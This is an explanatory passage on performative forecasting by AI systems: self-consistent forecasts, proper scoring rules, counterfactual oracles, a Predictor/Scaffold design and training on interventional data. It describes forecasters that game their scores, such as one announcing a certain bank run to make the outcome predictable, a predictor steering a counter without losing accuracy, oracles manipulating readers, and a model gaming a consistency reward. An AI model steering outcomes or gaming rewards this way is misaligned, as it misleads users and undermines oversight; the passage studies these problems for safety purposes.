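Publishing the corrected figure of 0.7625 would not settle the matter, because it would raise the chance again, to about 0.781. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still right once people have read it:

q = P(Y | do(forecast = q)).

If the firm replaces its chief executive, this means q = 0.725 + 0.5 × (q − 0.65), and the only solution is 0.80. If the firm keeps its chief executive, the forecast of 0.65 matches what lenders already expect, so publishing it changes nothing. Publication therefore doubles the advantage of replacing the chief executive, from 7.5 points to 15.

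Sometimes no forecast can stay accurate once people act on it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above one half. Many infections always occur without distancing and never occur with it. Any forecast above one half, such as 0.9, therefore leads to few infections, and any other forecast, such as 0.2, leads to many, so every forecast is wrong.

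A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a separate forecast for each action. "Many infections without distancing, few with it" remains correct whatever the government does. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and no confounder links the action with the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that for any causal diagram that violates these conditions, there are some cases in which no forecast is correct. An advisor who privately gives a board an interventional forecast for each option usually meets the first condition. That condition fails once lenders, employees or customers read the forecast and respond to it themselves.

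Other questions have several self-consistent answers. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes p, the chance of a run becomes

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

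| Published chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 | 0.203 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all come true. If the newspaper kept correcting its forecast, a forecast that started at 0.5 would drift down to 0.1, and one that started at 0.7 would drift up to 0.9.

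A self-consistent forecast always exists if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. There is only one if a change in the forecast always moves the outcome by less than a fixed fraction of that change, as with the lenders. The Covid example has no self-consistent forecast because the government's response jumps when the forecast reaches one half.

### What an ordinary score rewards

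A forecaster graded by the Brier score would announce that a run on the bank is certain, rather than publish any of the three self-consistent forecasts. The announcement raises the chance of a run to 94.6%. The forecast is therefore slightly too high, but it makes the outcome so predictable that it has the lowest expected penalty, as the table's last column shows.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this weakness in some cases, even when there is only one self-consistent forecast. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside reports that give some outcome zero probability. For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to self-consistency, but it must penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With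 three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee such closeness.

Boeken and colleagues propose removing the reward for predictability from the score. Besides the squared error, the expected Brier penalty contains p(1 − p), where p is the true chance. This part measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and a performative forecast can reduce it. If the same forecast q applies to n similar cases and Y happens in a share s of them, the payer can charge

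(s − q)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

On average this equals the squared error alone. All three self-consistent forecasts for the bank would then have an expected penalty of zero, and forecasting a run with certainty would have one of about 0.003. The method requires at least two comparable outcomes for each forecast, so it cannot be used to grade a forecast about one bank on one occasion. It also gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9.

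### The counterfactual oracle

An older proposal avoids self-reference by having the AI forecast what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worried that an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, might choose its answers to manipulate the people reading them. In their "counterfactual oracle", an answer is occasionally hidden from everyone at random. An automatic system waits for the outcome and grades the hidden answer with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, people read the answer, but the oracle gets zero reward whatever happens.

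The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when its answer cannot influence anything. Its best answer is the expected outcome given that nobody reads it, and there is always exactly one such value.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody saw the forecast, each company earned a fixed amount. When people saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if the network predicted 6 and people saw the forecast. The self-consistent forecast for this company would have been 10.5. During training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for those that people saw.

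*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) later showed that an ordinary sequence predictor could do the same job if its input included a marker indicating that its answer would be hidden. Comparing its forecasts with and without the marker gives an estimate of how much the prediction affects the outcome. For the firm with a new chief executive, the two forecasts would be 0.725 and 0.80.

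### What the counterfactual oracle gives up

A forecast made as if nobody will read it rests on an assumption that is false once the user reads it. Heitzig (2026) raises this objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, arguing that people consult an oracle so that its answer will influence them. But a user who wants a warning may want this kind of forecast. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. In the Covid example, the oracle would forecast many infections, and the government would then impose distancing.

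The design also has a practical drawback, because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If chance hides one answer in 100, users lose that answer and the oracle learns nothing from the other 99. Holtman's version hides answers only in the oracle's internal model, where users always see a blank screen. Real users still see every answer, but the oracle has to predict the effect of a blank screen that nobody has ever seen. Holtman suggests that it could learn from times when people received an answer to some unrelated question.

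The most serious limitation for advice on decisions is that the forecast's usefulness depends on what people do while it is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors try the treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden. How doctors choose whom to treat also matters. If boards that received no advice chose for their usual reasons, hidden trouble at the firms would still distort the forecast, and the oracle would learn to forecast 0.59 for a replacement instead of 0.725.

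A second oracle can also undo the design. If people ask another system when the first oracle's answer is hidden, the first oracle will predict a world in which they have read the second one's answer. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores its own influence but takes account of the other's. In the chief-executive example, if one oracle published q, the other would forecast 0.4 + 0.5q, so the two would agree only at 0.80, which is the self-consistent forecast again.

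### Treating published forecasts as interventions

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem between two parts of a system. The Predictor estimates probabilities from a fixed set of data, and the Scaffold, a separate layer of code, decides what to publish.

The Predictor treats a published forecast as set from outside, and it must answer questions such as "how likely is a bank run if the newspaper publishes 0.6?" Each of these questions has one correct answer given the Predictor's data and prior assumptions, whether or not a self-consistent forecast exists. In the bank example, the answers fill the table's second column. The design does not allow the effects of the Predictor's published forecasts to feed back into the same round of training, so the Predictor gets no reward for moving the outcome.

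Self-reference arises only when the Scaffold has to choose a number to publish. It looks for a value q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate of the chance of y in situation x, and Q̃ is the published forecast. If several values work, the Scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. One permitted criterion is the lowest predicted risk of harm, which would select 0.1 for the bank. The Scaffold can also withhold a forecast if publishing it would raise the predicted risk of a specified harm too far.

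If no value works, the Scaffold can publish one that comes close, but it should choose carefully. In the Covid example, the gap between forecast and outcome is smallest, at 0.5, when the forecast is exactly 0.5. The government would then do nothing, and many people would fall ill. A forecast of 0.51 is almost as close and would prevent the infections. Separate forecasts for each action would avoid having to choose between two misleading numbers.

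Another of the paper's examples shows why we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a predictor is steering events. A counter moves one step left or right at a time. Its chance of moving right equals the published forecast as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could steer the counter toward 10, without losing any accuracy, by forecasting 3/4 whenever the counter was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above.

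Bengio and colleagues propose a symmetry condition meant to exclude such preferences. A predictor that meets this condition must treat positions left and right of zero as mirror images, so it cannot steer the counter towards 10. It could still steer the counter towards zero, as they acknowledge. Their wider safety argument depends on assumptions about training that they support with reasoning rather than experiments.

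### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities so that the system doesn't have to choose one self-consistent forecast. In the main example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if the system gave it, because of how the founder and her investors would respond. A system that picked one would be setting the startup's chances on grounds that the founder never gave it.

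Heitzig considers readers who narrow the reported set and act on the part they find most convincing. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from readers acting on any part of it, including the empty part, which stands for receiving no answer. Requiring only that the outcome fall somewhere in the set would be too weak, since the range from 0 to 1 always meets that test. Several sets may meet the stricter requirement, and the oracle reports the smallest, which a theorem about ordered sets guarantees exists.

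If the oracle may report only intervals, the interval is often simple to work out. Suppose that higher forecasts never lower the chance of success, that this chance doesn't jump as the forecast changes, and that announcing a range never produces a result outside the range its individual values would produce. The interval then runs from the probability with no forecast to the self-consistent forecast reached by repeatedly correcting from there. For the firm, it is 0.725 to 0.80 with a replacement and the single value 0.65 without, so replacement ranks first.

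The startup's interval would be 0.1 to 0.4 if its chance of success without a forecast were 0.4. This interval leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although either forecast would be accurate if announced. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-consistent forecast, which gives 0.1 to 0.9 in a worked example. The variant treats the possible futures alike but would not help a founder decide whether to take a job instead.

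The system no longer has a choice to make, but its designers must still choose between the two variants. The narrower variant depends heavily on the starting point. If the startup had a 0.85 chance of success without a forecast, that variant would give an interval of 0.85 to 0.9. The oracle also has to predict how people would respond to many sets it will never announce, and its predictions can be corrected from outcomes only for the set it does announce. Heitzig lists this as an open problem.

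### Who should choose, and how the ranking changes

When an option has several self-consistent forecasts, choosing between them can amount to deciding whether to take that option. Suppose a firm that replaces its chief executive needs its lenders to renew a loan. If the published chance of survival is at least 0.70, they will renew it, and the firm's actual chance of survival will be 0.85. Otherwise they will refuse, and its chance will be 0.50. If the firm keeps its chief executive, it does not need the loan, and its chance of survival is 0.65.

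| Action | Published forecast | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Replace | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Keep | 0.65 | 0.65 |

If an advisor publishes a forecast of 0.85 for replacement, replacement becomes the better option, and if it publishes 0.50, replacement becomes the worse one. Either forecast would be accurate, so checking it against the results later would not reveal a mistake.

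The advisor's score is a poor basis for choosing which forecast to publish. For a firm that replaces its chief executive, 0.85 gets a better Brier score than 0.50 because the result is easier to predict. But if a refused loan left the firm with only a 0.10 chance of survival, publishing 0.10 would score even better. Developers could instead tell the advisor to pick whichever forecast is better for people. Rubi and Johannes point out that this would require giving it the right goals, which is the problem developers hoped to avoid by building a system that only makes predictions.

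If the advisor shows the board all three rows, the board can make the choice itself. Each row describes an intervention, which combines an action with a published forecast, and each intervention has a single interventional forecast. The board would choose to replace the chief executive and publish 0.85. This would not deceive the lenders, because the forecast is correct if they act on it. The board still runs the risk that lenders ignore the forecast or hear a gloomier one elsewhere.

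Requiring self-consistency also limits what anyone can do with this power. If the newspaper only wanted to make a bank run as unlikely as possible, it would announce that a run could not happen, which would reduce the chance to 8.1%. The best self-consistent forecast leaves the chance 1.9 points higher, at 10%, but readers can believe it. A newspaper that published convenient falsehoods would probably lose its influence over readers anyway.

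Letting the user choose is harder to defend when the forecast affects people who did not ask for it. The bank's depositors would want the newspaper to publish 0.1, but an investor who had bet on the bank's collapse would want 0.9. For public forecasts, the operator needs to fix and disclose a rule in advance, as Bengio and colleagues require of the Scaffold, so that no single user can pick the outcome.

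## What does ordinary training teach, and could training teach interventional forecasting?

Most training rewards a model for predicting what happened, or what people wrote, in cases where people chose their actions for their own reasons, so evidential forecasts about actions earn the most reward. Developers can change this by changing the training data, and have done so in several small systems. The most ambitious proposal exists only as a specification.

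### Why evidential forecasts are the default

Suppose a developer collects thousands of questions of the form "If this firm replaces its chief executive, will it survive for three years?" and trains a model on them with the Brier score. The developer can grade a question only if the firm did replace its chief executive. If the model answers q, its average penalty is therefore

P(A) × E[(q − Y)² | A] + P(not A) × 0,

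where E stands for an average and Y is 1 if the firm survives and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes q to make this penalty smaller. The slope of the penalty is 2 × P(A) × (q − P(Y | A)), which is zero only when q equals P(Y | A). In the chief-executive example, the model learns to answer 0.59. It never pays for a mistake about how the other firms would have fared with a replacement.

Using another strictly proper scoring rule would not help, because they all have the same best answer. More questions would only bring the model closer to 0.59. If the firms had decided by coin flip whether to replace their chief executive, the same training would produce 0.725 instead.

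If the model is also given background information x, its best answer becomes P(Y | A, x). This equals the interventional forecast if x includes all the confounders. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) proves a similar result for models that forecast a series of numbers, such as weekly sales, under a planned series of prices. Users compare the forecasts for two plans and interpret the difference as the effect of switching. For an ideal model trained on observational data, that difference is the true effect plus a confounding term, which disappears if the information the model uses blocks every back-door path. The proof does not depend on how the model is built.

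### Forecasters trained on real events

Several groups now train language models on forecasting questions with known answers. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used recent prediction-market questions to train a fairly small model that matched or beat larger ones such as OpenAI's o1. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five proper scoring rules on 7,076 questions drawn from news events. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the average of the eight.

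All five rules improved the forecasts, lowering the average Brier penalty on 965 new questions from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173. The choice of rule had a larger effect on calibration, where the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies ranged from 4 to 10 percentage points. But changing the rule could not make an evidential forecaster interventional.

The example questions in that study are unconditional, such as whether the American government will announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports by a certain date. Training on them gives a model no direct practice at comparing a user's options, but it does teach the model what other people's decisions reveal. For example, a model will lose points if it doesn't lower its estimate of a firm's chance of survival after the firm suddenly dismisses its chief executive. That inference is useful to a lender, but not to a board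 deciding whether to dismiss its own chief executive.

Developers could easily produce more conditional questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates training questions from daily news, and *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) has a language model write them from about 800 web sources. But developers could still grade only the questions whose conditions were met.

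Grading against market prices would avoid this limit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) trains a model to match the prices of busy prediction markets, because single outcomes depend heavily on luck. A conditional market has a price even if its condition is never met, so a developer could use that price to grade forecasts for options that nobody took. However, the price is an estimate of P(Y | A), so the model would still learn the evidential forecast.

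Some checks on forecasters also favour evidential answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) groups related questions, such as whether the space industry's revenue will exceed $1 trillion, whether the Democrats will win the House of Representatives, and how likely that revenue is if they win and if they don't. By the rules of probability, the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each condition, must equal the unconditional revenue forecast. The evidential forecasts for the firms pass this check, since 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.695, which is the overall survival rate. The interventional forecasts fail because they average to 0.6875. A developer who rewarded this kind of consistency on questions about actions would penalise correct interventional forecasts.

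Letting a model act during training does not by itself teach it interventional forecasting. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster that runs its own web searches, with a reward based on the Brier score. The model learned to search less and forecast better. It could learn the effects of searching because it chose its own searches, but the events it forecast depended on decisions that other people had made for their own reasons.

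### What a model can learn from text

Before any training on forecasts, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The usual score for this is also proper, so the best prediction is the distribution of words that follow similar passages. For example, after a news story about a board that has just replaced its chief executive, the best prediction reflects what happened to firms that did this and drew press coverage.

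But text also contains reports of experiments. A model that continued "In a randomised trial, women assigned to hormone therapy had" with figures from the older observational studies would predict the text badly, because the sentence reports an interventional result. Textbooks explain what confounders are, and company histories often say why a board acted. A language model can therefore learn to give either evidential or interventional forecasts, and which one a user gets may depend on what kind of text the question resembles. A plain question about what will happen if a firm replaces its chief executive looks more like business news than a trial report.

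### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A related error occurs when a model chooses an action and then predicts the result. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues illustrate this in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where it is always opens the box with the prize. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a record from the items before it, learns from many records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. The records do not show where the prize was before the expert chose.

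The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert opens a box, the model gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly assigns a probability of one to the prize being there.

Suppose the model now has to choose a box itself. It imitates the expert by picking at random from its own prediction, and picks box 1. If it then treats "box 1" as one more item in the record, it again becomes certain of finding the prize, just as it would have if it had picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

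The error disappears if the model treats its own choice as an intervention. The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, but the model's choice did not, so each location keeps its probability of one half. The adjustment formula then gives the chance of a prize as 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

The error can build up over repeated choices. In another example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model trained on the expert's records tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If the model treats its own choice as evidence, the choice favors machine 3, because an expert would be six times as likely to play that machine if it were the best one. This outweighs the failed attempt, and the probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 0.20 to 0.33. If the model treats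 its choice as an intervention, the probability falls to about 0.08.

Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for 20 rounds. When the model treated its choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and it settled on the best machine in only one run. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more machines at first and had settled on the best one by the end of every run.

A language model's actions are the words it writes. If an advisor recommends replacing the chief executive and then forecasts the result by continuing the text, it could treat its recommendation as a sign of hidden trouble and forecast 0.59, even though it had no information about any trouble when it made the recommendation. The error is small if the conversation has already revealed whether there is trouble.

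The paper also describes a way to train a model to avoid the error. The model chooses an action without seeing the hidden fact, then sees the outcome. Because its action cannot depend on that fact, ordinary scoring of its outcome forecasts teaches it the interventional forecast. To teach the model which action to choose, an expert who knows the hidden fact says what they would have done, and training penalizes the model if it gave that action a low probability.

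This requires an expert who is available throughout training, and old records can't replace one. If the expert opened box 1 in a record but the model opens box 2, the record doesn't show what the model would have found. A record of the expert opening box 2 on another occasion doesn't help, because the prize may have been somewhere else that time. Ortega and colleagues left training from old records as an open problem and thought any solution would need assumptions about the hidden facts.

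### Mistaking luck for skill

Some AI agents learn from records labelled with the final score. When a developer asks for a high score, the agent does what usually came before high scores in those records. It therefore relies on P(A | Y), the probability of the action given the outcome, which can be a bad guide to action even without a confounder.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show this with a game that has three actions, each equally common in the records. One action always earns 1 point. Another is a gamble that earns 1 point half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. Among the records that ended with exactly 1 point, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble. An agent that is asked for 1 point copies this mixture, so its average score is

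(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), asking an agent for a high score favours actions with a chance of a very good result over actions with a good average result. More records would not fix this, because the records the agent copies leave out the gambles that lost.

Paster and colleagues correct this by grouping the records so that a record's group is independent of its luck. They then replace each record's score with its group's average. In the game, every record of the gamble would get a score of −2.5, including the lucky ones. The corrected agent earned the maximum of 1 point, while the ordinary one averaged about zero. The corrected agent also did better at Connect Four against an opponent who plays partly at random, scoring 0.99 out of 1 compared with 0.80. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) similarly removes information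 about chance events from the description of the future that the agent aims for.

An advisor could make the same mistake if a user asked what the founders of billion-dollar companies did. The answer would include reckless bets that happened to pay off. Asking how each option would turn out is safer than asking which option successful people took.

### Teaching the do-operator with invented examples

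The Scientist AI proposal by Bengio and colleagues suggests two kinds of training example for teaching its Predictor to answer questions that contain the do-operator. The first comes from sampled causal graphs. A program could generate a small causal model, make statements about it, and ask what would happen under various interventions, using the model to calculate the right answers. In one model, hidden trouble might lead firms to replace their chief executive, so "replaced" and "do(replaced)" would call for different forecasts. In another, firms might decide by lottery, and the two forecasts would be the same.

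The second kind is performative prediction on a small scale. Developers would set up a toy situation in which publishing a forecast affects the outcome, then add the result to the training data. The Predictor should learn from such cases that setting a published forecast can change what happens afterwards but gives no evidence about what happened before. Both suggestions are only specifications, since the paper reports no trained Predictor and gives only a list of requirements for the step that would prepare the training data.

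Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) built something similar for tables of numbers. In *Do-PFN*, they trained a neural network on synthetic data from many invented causal models, including the results of interventions. Given a table of observational data, the trained network predicts the result of an intervention without being given the causal graph. It estimated effects accurately in a range of synthetic tests.

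Different causal models can still fit the same records. When they do, the network's best answer is an average over those models, weighted by how common each was in its training. Suppose the firms' records leave out trouble, and two kinds of invented world that fit the records were equally common in training. In one, hidden trouble distorts the comparison, and the interventional forecasts are 0.725 with a replacement and 0.65 without. In the other, there is no confounder, and the forecasts are 0.59 and 0.80. The network's forecasts will be about 0.66 with a replacement and 0.725 without. Its forecast will be higher with a replacement only if worlds with hidden trouble make up more than about 74% of the cases that fit the records. The developer's choice of invented worlds therefore determines the advice, and records from more firms would not change it.

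Training on synthetic data can also teach models to answer counterfactual questions about single past cases. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small networks similar to language models on sequences of numbers that followed the rule y = βx + u, where u was a background factor specific to each case. The networks learned to work out, from several pairs of x and y, what y would have been in one of those cases if x had been different. They made smaller errors when their training sequences were more varied.

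### Training on randomised experiments

The most direct way to teach interventional forecasts is to train on cases in which the action was chosen at random. The interventional forecast then gets the best ordinary score, as in the coin example.

As in conditional markets, adding a few random decisions to ordinary records barely changes the best answer if the model cannot tell which decisions were random. If every question includes how the decision was made, the model can learn both evidential and interventional forecasts, and the developer can get the interventional one by telling the model that a coin flip decided. The do-operator could serve as this label, but only if it marks random decisions in the training examples.

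Bai tested several kinds of training on Chronos-2, a model that forecasts numerical series. The tests used invented series in which a hidden or visible confounder affected both a control, such as price, and the outcome. Bai compared the model's estimate of the control's effect on the outcome from a confounded history with its estimate from a randomised one. The difference, which Bai calls the confounding gap, should be zero. The table gives results for two settings, one in which the model receives only the confounder's past values and one in which it also receives the future values.

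| Training | Reduction in the gap | Effect reported when the true effect is zero | Increase in ordinary forecasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.47 | – |
| Adding a "do" marker without training | almost none | – | none |
| Training with a "do" marker on confounded histories | 55% and 74% | 0.42 | 31% |
| Training the whole model on randomised series | 76% and 88% | 0.25 | 47% |
| Training a small add-on, with some data like the original training data | 52% and 61% | 0.41 | 1% |

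The marker did nothing by itself. When Bai trained the model to use it, the gap shrank, but mainly because the model started to exaggerate effects in randomised data too. It still reported an effect where there was none. Training on randomised series worked better and took only a few minutes on a laptop, but it made the model much worse at ordinary forecasting. Bai traced this decline to the model forgetting its original training, and nearly eliminated it by mixing in similar data and changing fewer of the model's parameters.

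When the true effect was zero, the model trained with the cheaper method still estimated an effect of 0.41, about as much as a simple regression that leaves out the confounder. The gap alone does not show this problem. The training removed the model's tendency to exaggerate confounding but left most of the confounding in its estimates. Results on physical equipment were also mixed. After full training, the model's estimates were about 0.7 times the true effect in a small wind tunnel and up to 2.1 times in a device that measures coloured light.

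For language models, the largest source of randomised data is research on people. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. The best model's predictions for unseen studies matched the distribution of people's answers 26% better than before training. When the model had trained on some of a study's conditions, its predictions for the others improved by 71%. These figures measure how well the model predicts answers under each condition, so a model could improve on them by learning how people usually answer surveys, without getting much better at predicting a treatment's effect.

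A lack of experiments on some kinds of decision also limits this approach. Researchers randomise message wording or drug doses far more often than mergers or changes of chief executive.

### Simulators that can replay a decision

In a simulator, developers can save the state of the world, run it forward with one action, then go back to the saved state and run it forward with another. This gives both outcomes for the same case, with the same background luck. Developers can't do this with real firms.

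Pairs like these carry more information than separate cases. According to *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026), Do-PFN and similar networks train on only one outcome per case, so their estimates of an effect contain the random noise of both outcomes. They also never learn how a case's two outcomes are related, and a counterfactual about a single past case depends on that relationship. The paper proposes training on both outcomes.

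*WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) presents a large collection of forecasting tasks built from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each history comes with two possible futures that differ only in the settings somebody imposes. The tasks are meant for testing models, but developers could generate training examples in the same way. Those examples would have to cover a wide range of settings, because every model tested did much worse when the future settings lay outside the range in the history.

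A model trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's causal assumptions. Ashok and colleagues know the exact effect of each setting because they wrote the relationships into the data. Engineers understand water pipes well enough to write a useful simulator of them. If consultants wrote a simulator of boards and firms, an advisor trained in it would mostly learn what the consultants already believed about replacing chief executives.

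### Rewarding consistent answers

Another approach needs no data about the effects of actions. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model answer a question, change one of the question's assumptions and answer again, then undo the change and answer a third time. The first and third answers should be the same, a property they call double counterfactual consistency. A developer can reward this consistency in training, or use it to reject inconsistent answers and try again, which took about four attempts on average.

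The researchers tried both uses on small open models with altered versions of school maths problems and short computer programs. Both generally produced clear improvements on the maths problems, and training produced slightly larger gains. The main exceptions were Qwen models, which did worse when the prompt included worked examples. On the programs, Llama models improved and others got worse. On the original maths problems, which the models had probably memorised, there was little or no gain over showing them examples.

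A model can also earn the reward by just repeating its first answer. Lin and colleagues had to stop training early to prevent this. When they let training continue in one case, a model failed to undo its change to the question but still learned to make its last answer match its first.

A more basic problem for forecasts about decisions is that evidential forecasts can pass a consistency test. A model might forecast 0.80 for a firm that keeps its chief executive, 0.59 if the firm replaces them, and 0.80 again once the replacement is undone. These answers are consistent but still rank the options wrongly for the board. Consistency could help a model carry out causal reasoning it is already capable of, but it provides no information about whether hidden trouble exists.

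### Can a model trained on fixed data learn more than associations?

Some researchers doubt that this kind of training can produce interventional forecasts. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that language models learn from passive, static text and therefore capture P(Y | X), while predicting the results of one's own actions requires P(Y | do(X)). *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) cites a similar argument by Zečević and colleagues, who call language models "causal parrots" because the models repeat causal facts from their training data without working anything out.

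The objection is right about what a model learns from cases in which people chose for their own reasons, but a fixed dataset can also include experiments. If a drug trial has already tested the action a user is considering, an advisor that repeats the trial's result gives a good interventional forecast. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* favours models that predict how an environment responds to actions, but acknowledges that these too can learn spurious correlations from passive data. The kind of data therefore seems to matter more than the kind of model.

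Forecasting the effects of actions that nobody has tested is harder. One approach is to start with a prior over causal models, meaning a judgement of how plausible each one is before seeing the data. Bengio and colleagues want their Predictor to weigh causal models by how well they explain everything in its data, and then use them to answer questions about interventions. They also assume that future events follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones, so what the Predictor learns from old cases applies to new ones. Do-PFN shows that a network can learn to predict the effects of interventions this way on a small scale, though its predictions still depend on its prior.

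Records of related experiments can also help. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 experimental records to test whether language models could predict the results of changes to the way AI systems are trained and run. Within the same research setting, giving the models knowledge from earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between their predictions and the true results by 0.27 for changes they had not seen. This could help more than switching models. The study gave the knowledge to existing models and left training on the records for later work.

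A model may even learn from passive data how to discover causes by experiment. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) trained agents only to imitate an expert's recorded experiments. When the agents could later run their own experiments, they discovered and used causal links that never appeared in their training data. An advisor with this skill could propose a small trial wherever one is practical.

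Developers can also do part of the calculation outside the model. *PROPHET* (2025) asks a language model how likely an outcome is in a given background situation and how likely that situation is, then uses an adjustment formula to combine the answers. In the board example, the model would estimate the survival rates for troubled and healthy firms and the share of firms in trouble, and a line of code would calculate the forecast. The model does not have to learn what the do-operator means, but someone still has to decide that trouble is the factor to ask about.

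## How can one test which forecast a model gives, and what have tests found?

A trained model may be able to give either kind of forecast, so a user can learn which kind it gives only by testing it. Scoring its forecasts against ordinary decisions would not help, because evidential forecasts score well on those decisions. Asking the model a question about the past is more useful, and the tester does not need to know the right answer.

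### Questions about the past

A board's decision today cannot change whether its firm was in trouble yesterday, so an interventional forecast must leave the probability of every earlier fact unchanged. In the chief-executive example, half the firms were in trouble before their boards decided anything, so the interventional probability of earlier trouble is 0.50 whether someone brings about a replacement or prevents one. The evidential probability is 0.80 if the firm replaced its chief executive and 0.20 if it did not.

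One can run the test by describing the same firm in two separate conversations, saying in one that the board plans to replace the chief executive and in the other that it plans to keep them. In each, the tester asks how likely the firm is to survive and how likely it was to have been in trouble already. If the answers about trouble differ, the model is treating the plan as evidence about the firm. This is not a mistake in itself, since a lender should reason the same way, but the board should not then read the difference between the survival forecasts as the effect of its choice.

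A model could answer 0.50 to the question about trouble and still give an evidential forecast of survival. To catch this, the tester can also ask how likely a troubled firm and a healthy firm are to survive a replacement. Suppose the model answers 0.50 and 0.95, and gives 0.59 for a firm whose condition is unknown. The share of troubled firms behind that forecast, w, then has to satisfy

0.50w + 0.95(1 − w) = 0.59,

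so w is 0.80. The forecast relies on the evidential share, even though the model gave 0.50 when asked directly. A forecast of 0.725 would imply a share of 0.50.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, ran an experiment close to this test. They told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, that a shopper saw a grocery product at a given price, and asked what the shopper had paid for it last time. Across 40 products, they varied the current price from zero to twice the regular price. The higher the current price, the higher the model's guesses about the past price and the price of a competing product. These correlations make sense in shop records, because an expensive shop is usually expensive every week, but they do not belong in a forecast of what would happen if a shop raised its price.

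The model's forecasts of demand were also wrong. In a survey of about 1,000 Americans, fewer people said they would buy a product as its price rose, but the model's simulated shoppers bought most often at mid-range prices. Describing traits such as each shopper's age and income helped only partly. Fixing the price of the competing product created a new problem, because simulated shoppers then always bought Coca-Cola when it cost the same as its rival or less, and never when it cost more.

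Gui and Toubia trace the errors to an ambiguous prompt. "The product is priced at $5" could mean that the price happens to be $5 or that somebody has set it to $5, and no model can answer both questions correctly from the same prompt. When they told the models that the price was drawn at random, the average error fell for every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. The new prompt also told the model to act as an expert on customers instead of as a customer, which may explain part of the improvement.

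### Changing who makes the choice

A tester can also describe the same replacement several times, changing only who decided on it. The table shows what each kind of forecaster should answer.

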